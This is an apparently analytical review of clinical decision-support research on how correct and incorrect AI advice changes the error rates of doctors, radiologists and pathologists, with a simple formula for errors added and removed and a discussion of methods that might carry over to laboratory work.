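# What clinical decision support studies show about AI assistance and human error, and which of their methods could be used in laboratories

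## What counts as an error, and how advice can add or remove one

Clinical decision support is software that advises a health worker about a particular patient. It combines facts about that patient with stored medical knowledge and shows a recommendation while the worker is still deciding, roughly as *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic errors, describes it. The first such systems were academic projects of the 1970s, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*. Many are now built into the electronic records that doctors use to order drugs and tests. Researchers have spent decades measuring how the advice affects people's mistakes. Laboratory workers now take guidance from AI systems too, but hardly anybody has counted the mistakes that follow. The medical studies are useful here mostly for their methods, some of which might show whether AI guidance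 makes laboratory work safer or more error-prone.

The medical studies cover three kinds of software. One is the rule-based alert, a warning that appears when an order breaks a rule that experts wrote in advance. Kaushal and Bates (2001), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)*, describe systems that check each new prescription against the patient's allergies, laboratory results and other drugs. Most decision support was still of this kind in early 2025, when *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* listed the usual complaints that the alerts are unspecific, are badly timed and don't account for much of the clinical context.

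An image detector picks out suspicious features in a scan. The one that Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed puts marks on breast X-rays to show the reader where to look, and leaves the verdict to the reader. (US law treats this group differently. Congress exempted some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices in 2016, but not software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.)

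Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can work from free-text notes, which the older rule-based systems could not. *A roadmap for medical large language models* describes uses such as summarising a record, pointing out missing information and proposing possible diagnoses. The worker can also ask follow-up questions. Errors are harder to count with LLM advice than with alerts, because an alert concerns one order and is either right or wrong, while a page of LLM advice can be right in most sentences and wrong in one.

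### One prescription, several kinds of mistake

A doctor orders amoxicillin, a penicillin, for a patient whose record mentions a past anaphylaxis (a life-threatening allergic reaction) to penicillin. The order is an error, meaning an action or decision that departs from what a stated reference standard defines as correct, whether or not harm follows. Some definitions are narrower. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, limits the term to acts and omissions that lead to a bad outcome or carry a significant potential for one. An amoxicillin order that omits the route of administration might not meet that definition, though Kaushal and Bates count it as a medication error.

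If a pharmacist spots the allergy and cancels the order, the error is a near miss, because somebody caught it before it caused harm. Sources differ on what to call it if the patient takes the drug and is unharmed. PSNet counts this as a near miss too. Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023), a glossary entry from the US military health system, calls it a no-harm event and reserves "near miss" for events that never reached the patient. The definition that requires someone to catch the error is more practical for counting, since a cancelled order leaves a trace in the records and an error that was harmless by luck usually doesn't.

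Suppose instead that the patient develops a rash. The rash is an adverse event, meaning harm to a person, and it is a preventable adverse event because an error caused it. The same rash in a patient with no known allergy would also be an adverse event, but nobody would have made a mistake.

Studies mostly count errors, because adverse events are much rarer. One hospital study that Kaushal and Bates reviewed recorded 25 adverse drug events in its whole baseline period. *Effects of computerized physician order entry and clinical decision support systems* (2003), a systematic review of twelve trials, concluded that these systems can cut medication errors substantially but that most studies were too small to detect a change in harm. A fall in errors is therefore good evidence of safety only if the errors that disappeared were dangerous.

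The reference standard is the test, judge or record that settles whether a decision was right. For the amoxicillin order, it could be the allergy entry, provided the entry is correct. An experimenter can set a more reliable standard by writing the answers beforehand. For *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues constructed nine prescribing scenarios with help from doctors and pharmacists. Each scenario had exactly one drug that was plainly unsafe for the patient, and a consultant physician reviewed them independently. Studies of real care often rely instead on two clinicians who read the chart separately, and PSNet notes that even highly trained reviewers usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event took place. Reviewers' views of what was preventable also change as medicine improves, so the measured rate of preventable events can change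 even when clinicians' behaviour doesn't.

Now add the software. Say the allergy appears only in an old letter and not in the field that the software checks. No alert appears. The doctor, who would normally have read the letter, takes the absence of a warning as clearance and signs the order. This is an omission error, a mistake that the worker misses because the aid gave no warning. Or say that the patient has no allergy at all, but a misfiled entry triggers an alert, and the doctor withholds an antibiotic that the patient needs. This is a commission error, a mistake that comes from following wrong advice. (The patient-safety literature also uses both words without any computer in view: commission for doing something wrong, omission for failing to do the right thing. In that older sense the withheld antibiotic would be an omission, which is a good way to get confused when reading across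 the two fields.)

Both stem from automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. The review describes it as plausible that fluent, confident LLM text makes the bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. Not every mistake that follows wrong advice is automation bias, since the doctor might have overlooked the letter anyway. Telling the difference requires knowing how often the same people make mistakes without the aid.

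### The accounting for a yes-or-no decision

We can reduce the task to deciding whether a drug is safe for a particular patient. The unaided error rate, e, is the share of these decisions that the worker gets wrong without the aid. The advice error rate, q, is the share on which the aid's advice is wrong, counting the absence of an alert as advice that the drug is safe. We assume for now that the two sets of mistakes are independent, so the aid is no more likely to be wrong on cases the worker would get wrong alone than on other cases.

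The worker and the aid can then be right or wrong in four combinations. If both are right, the advice changes nothing. The same is true if both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only for cases in which the human's and the AI's recommendations differ, because when they agree, nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice or just held the same view.

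That leaves the disagreements. On a share e × (1 − q) of decisions the worker is wrong and the advice is right. The correction rate r is the fraction of these mistakes that the advice puts right. On a share (1 − e) × q the worker is right and the advice is wrong, and the misleading rate m is the fraction of these correct decisions that the advice overturns. Subtract the errors removed from the errors added:

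change in error rate = (1 − e) × q × m − e × (1 − q) × r

A positive result means that the aid makes this worker worse.

Researchers can observe r and m by asking for one answer before the advice and another after it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) did this with 46 lay participants, who classified fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue. The study used a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues in which "relative AI reliance" corresponds to r and "relative self-reliance" to 1 − m. Other papers, including *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), call rejecting right advice under-reliance and accepting wrong advice over-reliance.

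This example uses invented numbers to show how the formula behaves. The advice is wrong 5% of the time (q = 5%), right advice fixes half of the worker's mistakes (r = 50%), and wrong advice overturns 30% of the worker's correct decisions (m = 30%). A novice who errs on 20% of decisions without the aid and an expert who errs on 1% each use it for 1,000 decisions.

| Per 1,000 decisions (invented numbers) | Novice, e = 20% | Expert, e = 1% |
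|---|---|---|
| Errors without the aid | 200 | 10 |
| Errors removed by right advice | 95 | about 5 |
| Errors added by wrong advice | 12 | about 15 |
| Errors with the aid | 117 | about 20 |

The novice's error rate falls from 20% to 11.7%, while the expert's roughly doubles, from 1% to about 2.0%. The aid is the same in both columns. Because the expert starts with few errors and many correct decisions, the aid introduces more errors than it corrects.

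Errors added and errors removed balance when e / (1 − e) equals q / (1 − q) multiplied by m / r, which here means an e of about 3.1%. If people followed wrong advice as readily as right advice (m = r), the break-even would be e = q, and the aid would help anyone who errs more often than it does. The break-even is below q when people follow right advice more readily than wrong advice (m < r). To avoid a net increase in errors, the expert would have to keep m under about 10% while still letting right advice fix half of the mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment in which wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less than inexperienced ones, so an m that low may be plausible for an expert, and using a single m for everybody is a simplification.

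Getting people to follow advice more often therefore won't necessarily reduce errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a non-medical experiment, found that richer displays of the AI's advice led participants to follow it more often, but not to distinguish right advice from wrong any better. Because the AI was right on 75% of trials, following it more often still raised the share of trials on which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, from 61.8% to 66.9%. In the formula, raising r and m by the same factor leaves the break-even point unchanged but magnifies the aid's existing benefit or harm, so the novice would gain more and the expert would lose more.

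Strigini and colleagues, working from reliability engineering, had arrived at much the same accounting by splitting the reader's failures according to whether the aid had succeeded or failed on the case. In the terms above, a worker errs on e × (1 − r) of the cases with right advice and on e + (1 − e) × m of the cases with wrong advice. For the expert those figures are 0.5% and about 31%. Even an aid that never erred would leave the novice with a 10% error rate, because right advice corrects only half of the novice's mistakes. Any further improvement has to come from the person or from how the advice is delivered.

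### What the formula leaves out

The independence assumption is the easiest to doubt, because cases that are hard for people tend to be hard for software too. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 film readers judged 180 mammograms both with and without a detector. The original study had found no significant average effect. The reanalysis instead estimated the chance that a reader of a given skill would catch a cancer of a given difficulty with the detector and without it, and took the difference as the detector's effect. As the paper points out, that difference equals the share of decisions that the aid corrected minus the share that it made wrong, so the average can be near zero even when the aid causes many changes of both kinds.

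The detector apparently helped some readers and hurt others. Among the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from normal films, it raised the share of the 45 easier cancers they caught by 1.6 percentage points. Among the 6 best readers, it lowered the share of the 15 difficult cancers they caught by 14.5 points. Unlike the expert in the invented example, these six had many errors left to fix, since they missed about 60% of the difficult cancers unaided. The problem was the detector, which had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones.

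This pattern is a reason to look for similar splits in newer data, but it isn't a reliable estimate of their size. Povyakalo and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines between readers and between cases after looking at a plot of the results. Six readers is a small group, and the interval around the 14.5 points runs from about 3 to 26. The software also dates from the era of X-ray film.

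The worker and the aid may tend to be wrong on the same cases. Let c be the extra share of decisions on which both are wrong, beyond what independence predicts. Both kinds of disagreement then shrink by c, and the error rate is higher by c × (r − m). With the invented numbers, the increase is small. Even if all of the aid's wrong advice fell on cases that the novice already gets wrong, the novice's final error rate would be 12.5% instead of 11.7%. Shared errors may do more harm in a way the formula leaves out, because a second opinion that agrees looks like confirmation, and whoever might have checked the decision next may not bother.

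The averages can also mislead if r and m vary from case to case. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with made-up but realistic figures for a screening programme in which 90% of cancers are easy to see and 10% are difficult. Making the detector ten times more reliable on the easy cancers lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers detect these cancers almost as well when the detector misses them. The same improvement on the difficult cancers lowers the overall rate to 17.1%.

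The formula also omits vigilance. It treats e as a fixed property of the worker, but a doctor who knows that software checks for allergies may stop reading old letters, and may check less carefully for problems that the software was never built to find. Strigini and colleagues warn against assuming that wrong advice is equivalent to no advice. A study therefore needs an arm with no aid, because comparing right advice with wrong advice does not measure e. Lyell and colleagues included such an arm, and each participant prescribed with correct alerts, with incorrect alerts and with none.

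The software also creates new tasks and new kinds of mistakes. Kaushal and Bates mention a doctor who opens the wrong record from an on-screen list and orders a drug for the wrong patient, and a faulty default dose that leads to bad orders. At one hospital, the layout of the potassium chloride ordering screen at first increased the number of dangerous orders that staff had to intercept. The formula doesn't cover these errors because none of them is a disagreement between a worker's judgement and a piece of advice.

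All four quantities can also change over time. Readers may grow complacent about an aid or learn where it fails, and workers who rely on one for years may lose some of the skill that kept e low. A better aid might even raise m if people respond to its record by checking less. The formula also gives every mistake the same weight, whether it is needlessly withholding an antibiotic or giving one that causes anaphylaxis. When missed dangers and false alarms differ greatly in the harm they do, it makes more sense to apply the formula to each separately.

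The kinds of study used in medicine measure different parts of this account. Experiments that insert wrong advice estimate m, and also r if they include right advice and an arm with no aid. Studies in which clinicians read the same cases with and without an aid measure e and the net change for the mix of cases the researchers chose. Trials in working clinics measure the net change at the aid's real q, including the effects of altered vigilance and new tasks, but seldom separate r from m. Before-and-after studies measure that net change combined with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, though they can also detect a drift in e if they run long enough. Automatic counts of near misses include only the errors that somebody caught.

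## Experiments that insert wrong advice

The misleading rate, m, is hard to measure in ordinary care. Good software is rarely wrong, and the cases it gets wrong are often difficult for people too, so a doctor's mistake may be due as much to the case as to the advice. Experimenters avoid both problems by writing the wrong advice themselves. They decide how often it appears and in which cases, and they can show one doctor a right recommendation and another a wrong one for the same patient.

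A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences followed the usual steps. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the public entry the team filed beforehand, describes them. Doctors diagnosed six patients from written case descriptions and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A computer randomly assigned each doctor to one of two groups. One group got recommendations without deliberate errors. The other got the same six cases, but the researchers had planted wrong diagnostic information in three of the recommendations. Each doctor listed three likely diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers who did not know the doctor's group scored the answers against a fixed rubric.

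Random assignment makes the two groups about equally skilled on average. Both groups see the same cases, so case difficulty can't explain a difference between them. Blinded scoring stops reviewers from marking one group more harshly. Any remaining difference is due to the planted errors or chance.

Turning that effect into a value for m takes one more measurement, the accuracy of people who get no advice at all. They are right on a share 1 − e of decisions. If wrong advice overturns a fraction m of those, and never leads anybody to the right answer by accident, then accuracy with wrong advice is (1 − e) × (1 − m), and so

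m = 1 − (accuracy with wrong advice ÷ accuracy with no aid)

Some experiments have no unaided group and compare wrong advice with right advice. Right advice fixes some mistakes, so it normally raises accuracy above the unaided level. Dividing by this higher accuracy gives an upper bound on m, and the true value could be much lower.

### The Lahore trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians, 22 in each group. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for the six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, conventional references or both. About 70% of each group chose to look at ChatGPT's recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

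Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average (standard deviation 19.7), and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3% (standard deviation 30.5). The difference was 11.6 percentage points before statistical adjustment and 14.0 points after it (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The difference was larger for the top diagnosis alone, with scores of 90.5% and 76.1% and an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). Scores varied more in the group with errors, as one would expect if the bad advice badly misled some doctors on some cases and did not affect the others.

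These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors did not affect performance on the clean cases, the loss was about 28 points on each of the other three. If doctors who never opened the advice were also unaffected, the loss among those who did was closer to 40 points. Both figures are rough, because a doctor who caught one error might have started to doubt the good recommendations too and done worse on the clean cases.

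The trial shows that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, even when they have had training and can ignore it. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without it. Their score of 73.3% when half the recommendations contained deliberate errors might still be higher than they would have scored alone.

### Prescriptions, mammograms and tissue slides

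Researchers ran experiments like this long before LLMs. In 2012 Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of automation bias and proposed measuring it by counting "negative consultations", in which a person gives up a right answer for the software's wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report that the review found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical fields. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong software advice makes an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. Lyell and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Goddard and colleagues asked general practitioners what they would prescribe in written scenarios. Wrong advice turned a significant number of right answers into wrong ones, and harder scenarios didn't make this more common.

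Lyell and colleagues then tested this in electronic prescribing. Their 120 participants were medical students in their last two years, and each did three of the nine prescribing scenarios without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with faulty ones. In every scenario with faulty alerts, the software made both kinds of mistake, failing to flag the one dangerous drug and flagging a safe one. The students knew that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and the alert window gave direct access to a drug reference that would have shown whether the software was right.

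Without software, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut this to 8.3%, but software that failed to warn them raised it to 77.8%, which suggests that they were checking less when they had the software. They wrongly withheld a safe drug in 7.4% of scenarios without software, 5.3% with correct alerts and 64.3% with a false alarm.

Neither interruptions nor longer scenarios changed these errors. However, the longer scenarios may not have been hard enough to test the effect of workload, because they barely raised the error rate even without alerts. The participants were also beginners, and only 7 of the 120 had any previous training in electronic prescribing.

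*Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, whose main question was the effect of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, beside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The suggestions were all right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The three groups did almost equally well when the advice was right, so a test that used only correct advice would have missed the difference between them.

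The same review describes a smaller study of how an AI's misses affect readers. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI.

People follow wrong advice from other people as well as from machines. Gaube and colleagues had humans write all the advice in their experiment and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). "Automation bias" may therefore partly be ordinary deference to advice. To measure how much of it is specific to machines, an experiment would need a human adviser as a comparison.

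Rosbach and colleagues used the errors of a working model, which is unusual in these experiments. They asked 28 people who handle pathology samples professionally, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Everyone did the task unaided and then, two weeks later, with the model's estimates. Each round had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

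In 560 aided readings, participants changed their answer to agree with the model 67 times, correcting a mistake 29 times and introducing one 38 times. The reported automation bias rate is 38 divided by 560, or about 7%, in line with the range from the 2012 review. This rate differs from m because its denominator includes every aided reading, even those where the model was right and could not have misled anyone. Dividing only by the readings where the pathologist started right and the model was wrong would give a higher rate. Much of the literature's apparent disagreement about the size of automation bias (7% here, more than half among Lyell's students) probably comes from such differences in the denominator.

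The result also depends on how error is defined. Under the 25% threshold, the switches towards the model added nine more mistakes than they removed. But the model reduced the average distance from the true percentage, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Some of the 67 switches would presumably have happened without any model, because visual estimates of this kind vary a lot. The study can't show how many because it had no second unaided reading.

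Time pressure did not make misleading switches more frequent (19 of 280 readings both with and without the countdown), but the answers after such a switch were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points, against 19.4 without it). Participants also moved slightly further towards the model's estimate under the countdown. With only 38 misleading switches in total, the equal frequency is weak evidence that time pressure has no effect on how often they happen. The authors also acknowledge that a countdown is a poor imitation of a long worklist.

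### Training, explanations and warnings

The Lahore trial shows that wrong advice still has a large effect on doctors after 20 hours of training. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training helped, although it is often read as evidence that training fails. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25. In older studies, mostly outside medicine, people were exposed to failures of the automation, taught about automation bias or prompted to verify, and Lyell and colleagues describe the success of these attempts as limited. One reason may be that some people look up everything they need to catch the error and follow the wrong advice anyway.

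In theory, explanations should work better, because a reader who can see why a system reached its answer should be able to spot a bad reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was present. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model that had deliberately been given a systematic bias.

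The standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the loss, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2023). This comparison is more useful than the one in Lahore because the baseline shows that biased advice was worse than none. However, the explanations were highlighted images, and an LLM's written argument might be easier to check or just more persuasive.

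The timing of the advice may matter more. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a finding by a researcher named Xu that people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. Physicians did so too, particularly when an LLM's explanation came first. This also complicates measuring m, because a study that collects participants' answers before showing the advice may protect them from the bias it is meant to measure. Its m may therefore be lower than in a clinic where the advice is already on the screen.

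The Lahore team next tested warnings, in a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set general expectations, and a cue for each case. The cue showed the average of accuracy ratings from three LLMs of different model families, with a red, amber or green light. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016).

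This is the most encouraging result for any remedy here. The interval excludes zero, but its lower end is an effect too small to matter much. The gain is about half of the 14.0 points lost in the earlier trial, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different groups of doctors. The averages also mix clean and altered cases. Scores would rise if doctors accepted more good advice because of a green light or rejected more bad advice because of a red one, so the overall difference can't separate a higher r from a lower m. It also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

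A bigger doubt is that researchers planted the errors. Three other LLMs have a good chance of detecting a mistake planted in a fourth model's answer, because nothing about the case led them to the same mistake. When ChatGPT goes wrong by itself, the other LLMs may get the case wrong too, and the light could then be green despite the error. A test on an LLM's natural errors would settle this, which no inserted-error trial can do.

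Another option is for the system to withhold advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians' diagnoses made alone, with all of the AI's advice, and with uncertain advice withheld. On cases where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 63% alone, 53% with all of the advice and 62% with uncertain advice withheld. The paper's full title adds that the method increases false negatives, meaning missed diagnoses. This fits with Lyell's students, who took the absence of advice as reassurance.

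### From planted errors to real ones

The last column of this table applies the formula above to the published accuracies. Where a study had no unaided comparison, the column gives only an upper bound. These figures are calculated from group averages and have no confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Right without the wrong advice | Right with it | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues, silence about a dangerous drug | 50.9% (no aid) | 22.2% | 56% |
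| Lyell and colleagues, false alarm about a safe drug | 92.6% (no aid) | 35.7% | 61% |
| Ten breast-screening readers, cancer not marked | 71% (no aid) | 39% | 45% |
| Selective-prediction study, wrong AI diagnosis | 63% (no aid) | 53% | 16% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | 79.7% (right advice) | 19.8% | at most 75% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers | 82.3% (right advice) | 45.5% | at most 45% |

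Estimates of the misleading rate run from 16% to 61%, and even the lowest is above the roughly 10% that the expert in the invented example could tolerate. The people, tasks and errors all differ between rows, so the table can't show which of these matters most. A clinician who has already worked out a diagnosis, for example, may have much more reason for confidence than a medical student facing a false alarm.

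Critics usually object that these experiments make advice wrong far too often. Half of the recommendations given to the Lahore treatment group were wrong, as were 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography study. The objection is right about the average losses, which depend on how often the advice is wrong. If wrong advice lowers a doctor's score by 28 points on each affected case, an assistant that is wrong half the time lowers the average score by 14 points compared with a flawless one, while an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time lowers it by 1.4. The 14-point loss in the Lahore trial is therefore not the expected harm from using ChatGPT.

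This objection is weaker against the estimates of m, which apply only to cases where the advice is wrong. If a study has an unaided group, a reader can combine these estimates with a real system's rate of wrong advice. On Lyell's figures, the software would have to fail to flag 59% of dangerous drugs before the students missed more of them than they did unaided. But false alarms on only about 3.6% of safe drugs would make the students withhold more of them than they did unaided. Even that margin is uncertain, because the small benefit when the software correctly gave no alert on safe drugs was not statistically significant. The two thresholds are so far apart because the students' unaided error rates on dangerous and safe drugs were so different.

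Raising the rate of wrong advice is also the only way to see the effect in a small sample. The registered plan for the Lahore study was 25 doctors per group, enough to detect a difference of 8 points. Required sample size grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 1.4 points would take more than 800 doctors per group. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a large trial at a natural error rate, pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong on 120 (2.3%). Pathologists switched from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 12 of those. In Lahore, 22 doctors supplied 66 readings with wrong advice. At an error rate of 2.3%, collecting that many would have taken about 480 doctors with six cases each.

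The lung study is also a partial check on whether m in real use resembles m in the experiments. Pathologists agreed with the AI's wrong diagnosis on 93 of the 120 readings, but on 81 of these they had also been wrong without it. At most 39 readings can therefore have started out right, and pathologists changed 12 of them to the AI's wrong diagnosis, so m was at least 31%. That is in the middle of the range from the inserted-error experiments, although the AI in the lung study was wrong only a small fraction as often as the AI in those experiments. Twelve readings are very few to base a percentage on, and some pathologists may have changed their minds for unrelated reasons, but the result is evidence against the view that misleading rates are high only because the experiments give people so much bad advice.

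If anything, the artefact could have the opposite effect. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which people caught fewer failures when the automation was more reliable, presumably because they had stopped expecting any. Participants who see an error in every second recommendation have more reason to be wary than a doctor whose software has been right for months. Starting a session with ten mammograms that come with correct advice only modestly replicates that experience. An experiment could test this by giving different groups different error rates and comparing m between them.

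The 81 shared mistakes show another weakness of inserted errors. Researchers usually insert them without regard to which cases people find hard, which makes the comparison clean. But on at least two-thirds of the AI's errors in the lung study, people had no right answer for the AI to overturn. Multiplying an experimental m by a real advice error rate will therefore overstate the number of new mistakes.

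The experimenter also decides how obvious each planted error is, and we would learn little about subtle errors from an m measured with blatant ones. Rosbach and colleagues used a working model partly to avoid this choice. Written cases also simplify the task by supplying the relevant facts in tidy form. A doctor on a ward has to find those facts, and may not look for them if the advice already sounds complete.

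Nobody in these studies could hurt a patient, and it isn't obvious whether this made errors more or less common. Real consequences should make people more careful, but the Lahore doctors also had more than 12 minutes per case and no patients waiting. The best evidence that wrong advice also misleads clinicians in practice comes from heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians treating real patients accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs for the rhythm or to prevent clots. The study had no comparison group reading the same tracings without the label, so the clinicians may have made some of these mistakes anyway.

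## Diagnostic studies with and without an aid

Planted errors show how people respond to bad advice, but not whether a working aid makes them better or worse overall. To measure that, researchers let the software make its own mistakes and compare people's error rates with and without it. The right answers are hard to establish because nobody wrote them in advance.

In a reader study, people interpret stored cases with and without the aid, and a panel of experts usually supplies the correct answers. In a back-to-back study, doctors examine the same patient twice in a row, and the second examination reveals some of what the first one missed. In a screening trial, researchers count the people who had a normal result but received a diagnosis before their next appointment.

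### Reading stored cases

The best-known LLM study of this kind is now mostly of historical interest. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 US physicians in late 2023, giving them an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal references, and half had only the references. The cases came from real patients and were unpublished, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Each doctor worked in only one condition, so the study compared two groups on the same cases rather than each doctor's performance with and without GPT-4. Two physicians who didn't know which group the doctor was in graded each answer against a rubric that gave credit for the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

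Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 18 points above the doctors without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The odds of an at least partly correct final diagnosis were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 (0.9 to 4.0), which could be a real improvement that 50 doctors were too few to establish.

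Nobody knows why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial tested neither explanation. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was also slightly unfair to the doctors, because a researcher had refined GPT-4's prompt over several attempts, while 14 of the 50 doctors had used ChatGPT at most once before.

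Later trials changed the task or the tool. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gave 92 physicians five cases on patient management. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with the doctor, because the doctors in Goh's trial had done so much worse than GPT-4 alone. Goh's 2024 result is best read as a finding about doctors who were given an early chatbot and no training in how to use it, and it is weak evidence about LLM advice in general.

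Group averages can also hide large differences between people. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for these differences among 140 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 patients and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 kinds of finding. Most radiologists read 30 cases with the AI's probabilities on screen and 30 different cases without. The other 33 read the same 60 cases under every condition, with two weeks between sessions to let them forget the cases. The reference standard was the average probability given by five chest specialists.

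Without the AI, radiologists' answers differed from the specialists' by an average of between 6 and 14 points. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. On the broadest question, whether the X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from a 5.6-point reduction to an 8.9-point increase. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

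More surprisingly, unaided accuracy didn't predict it either. The novice in the invented example had the same m as the expert, but gained because there were more mistakes to fix. If weaker readers also follow wrong advice more often, as inexperienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment with planted errors, this could roughly cancel out the gain from having more mistakes to fix.

A radiologist who does badly on a case through bad luck will probably do better on the same case next time, with or without AI. If researchers use the same readings to measure both skill and improvement, unlucky readers look like weak readers whom the AI helped. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. When they deliberately skipped that step, they found a strong but spurious correlation. Any claim that weak readers gain and strong readers lose needs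 this check, including the one from the reanalysis of film mammograms described earlier.

The AI's accuracy mattered a lot. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists', but rose by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. Only 371 readings involved an AI error that large, compared with about 176,000 in the accurate group. Yu and colleagues warn that the cases the AI gets badly wrong may differ from the rest in other ways, so these figures don't isolate how radiologists respond to an incorrect AI probability.

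A study that uses an expert panel as its reference standard measures agreement with experts, which can differ from accuracy. If the panel and the radiologist miss the same shadow, the study counts the reading as correct. An aid that moves everyone towards the majority view would score well even if it found no extra disease.

### Examining the same patient twice

A panel can only judge what is in the stored case. During a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera, a doctor may overlook a polyp on the screen or never point the camera at it. A repeat examination can find some polyps missed in either way.

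*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Miss Rate of Colorectal Neoplasia*, by Wallace, Sharma and colleagues, used this approach to test a detector that points out possible polyps. The study enrolled 230 patients at eight centres in Italy, the UK and the US. Each patient had two colonoscopies on the same day, one with the detector and one without, in random order. Laboratory analysis of the tissue confirmed which growths were adenomas, the type that can develop into cancer. Because the colonoscopies were on the same day, any adenoma found only in the second had been missed in the first. The miss rate is the number of these missed adenomas divided by the total number found across the two colonoscopies.

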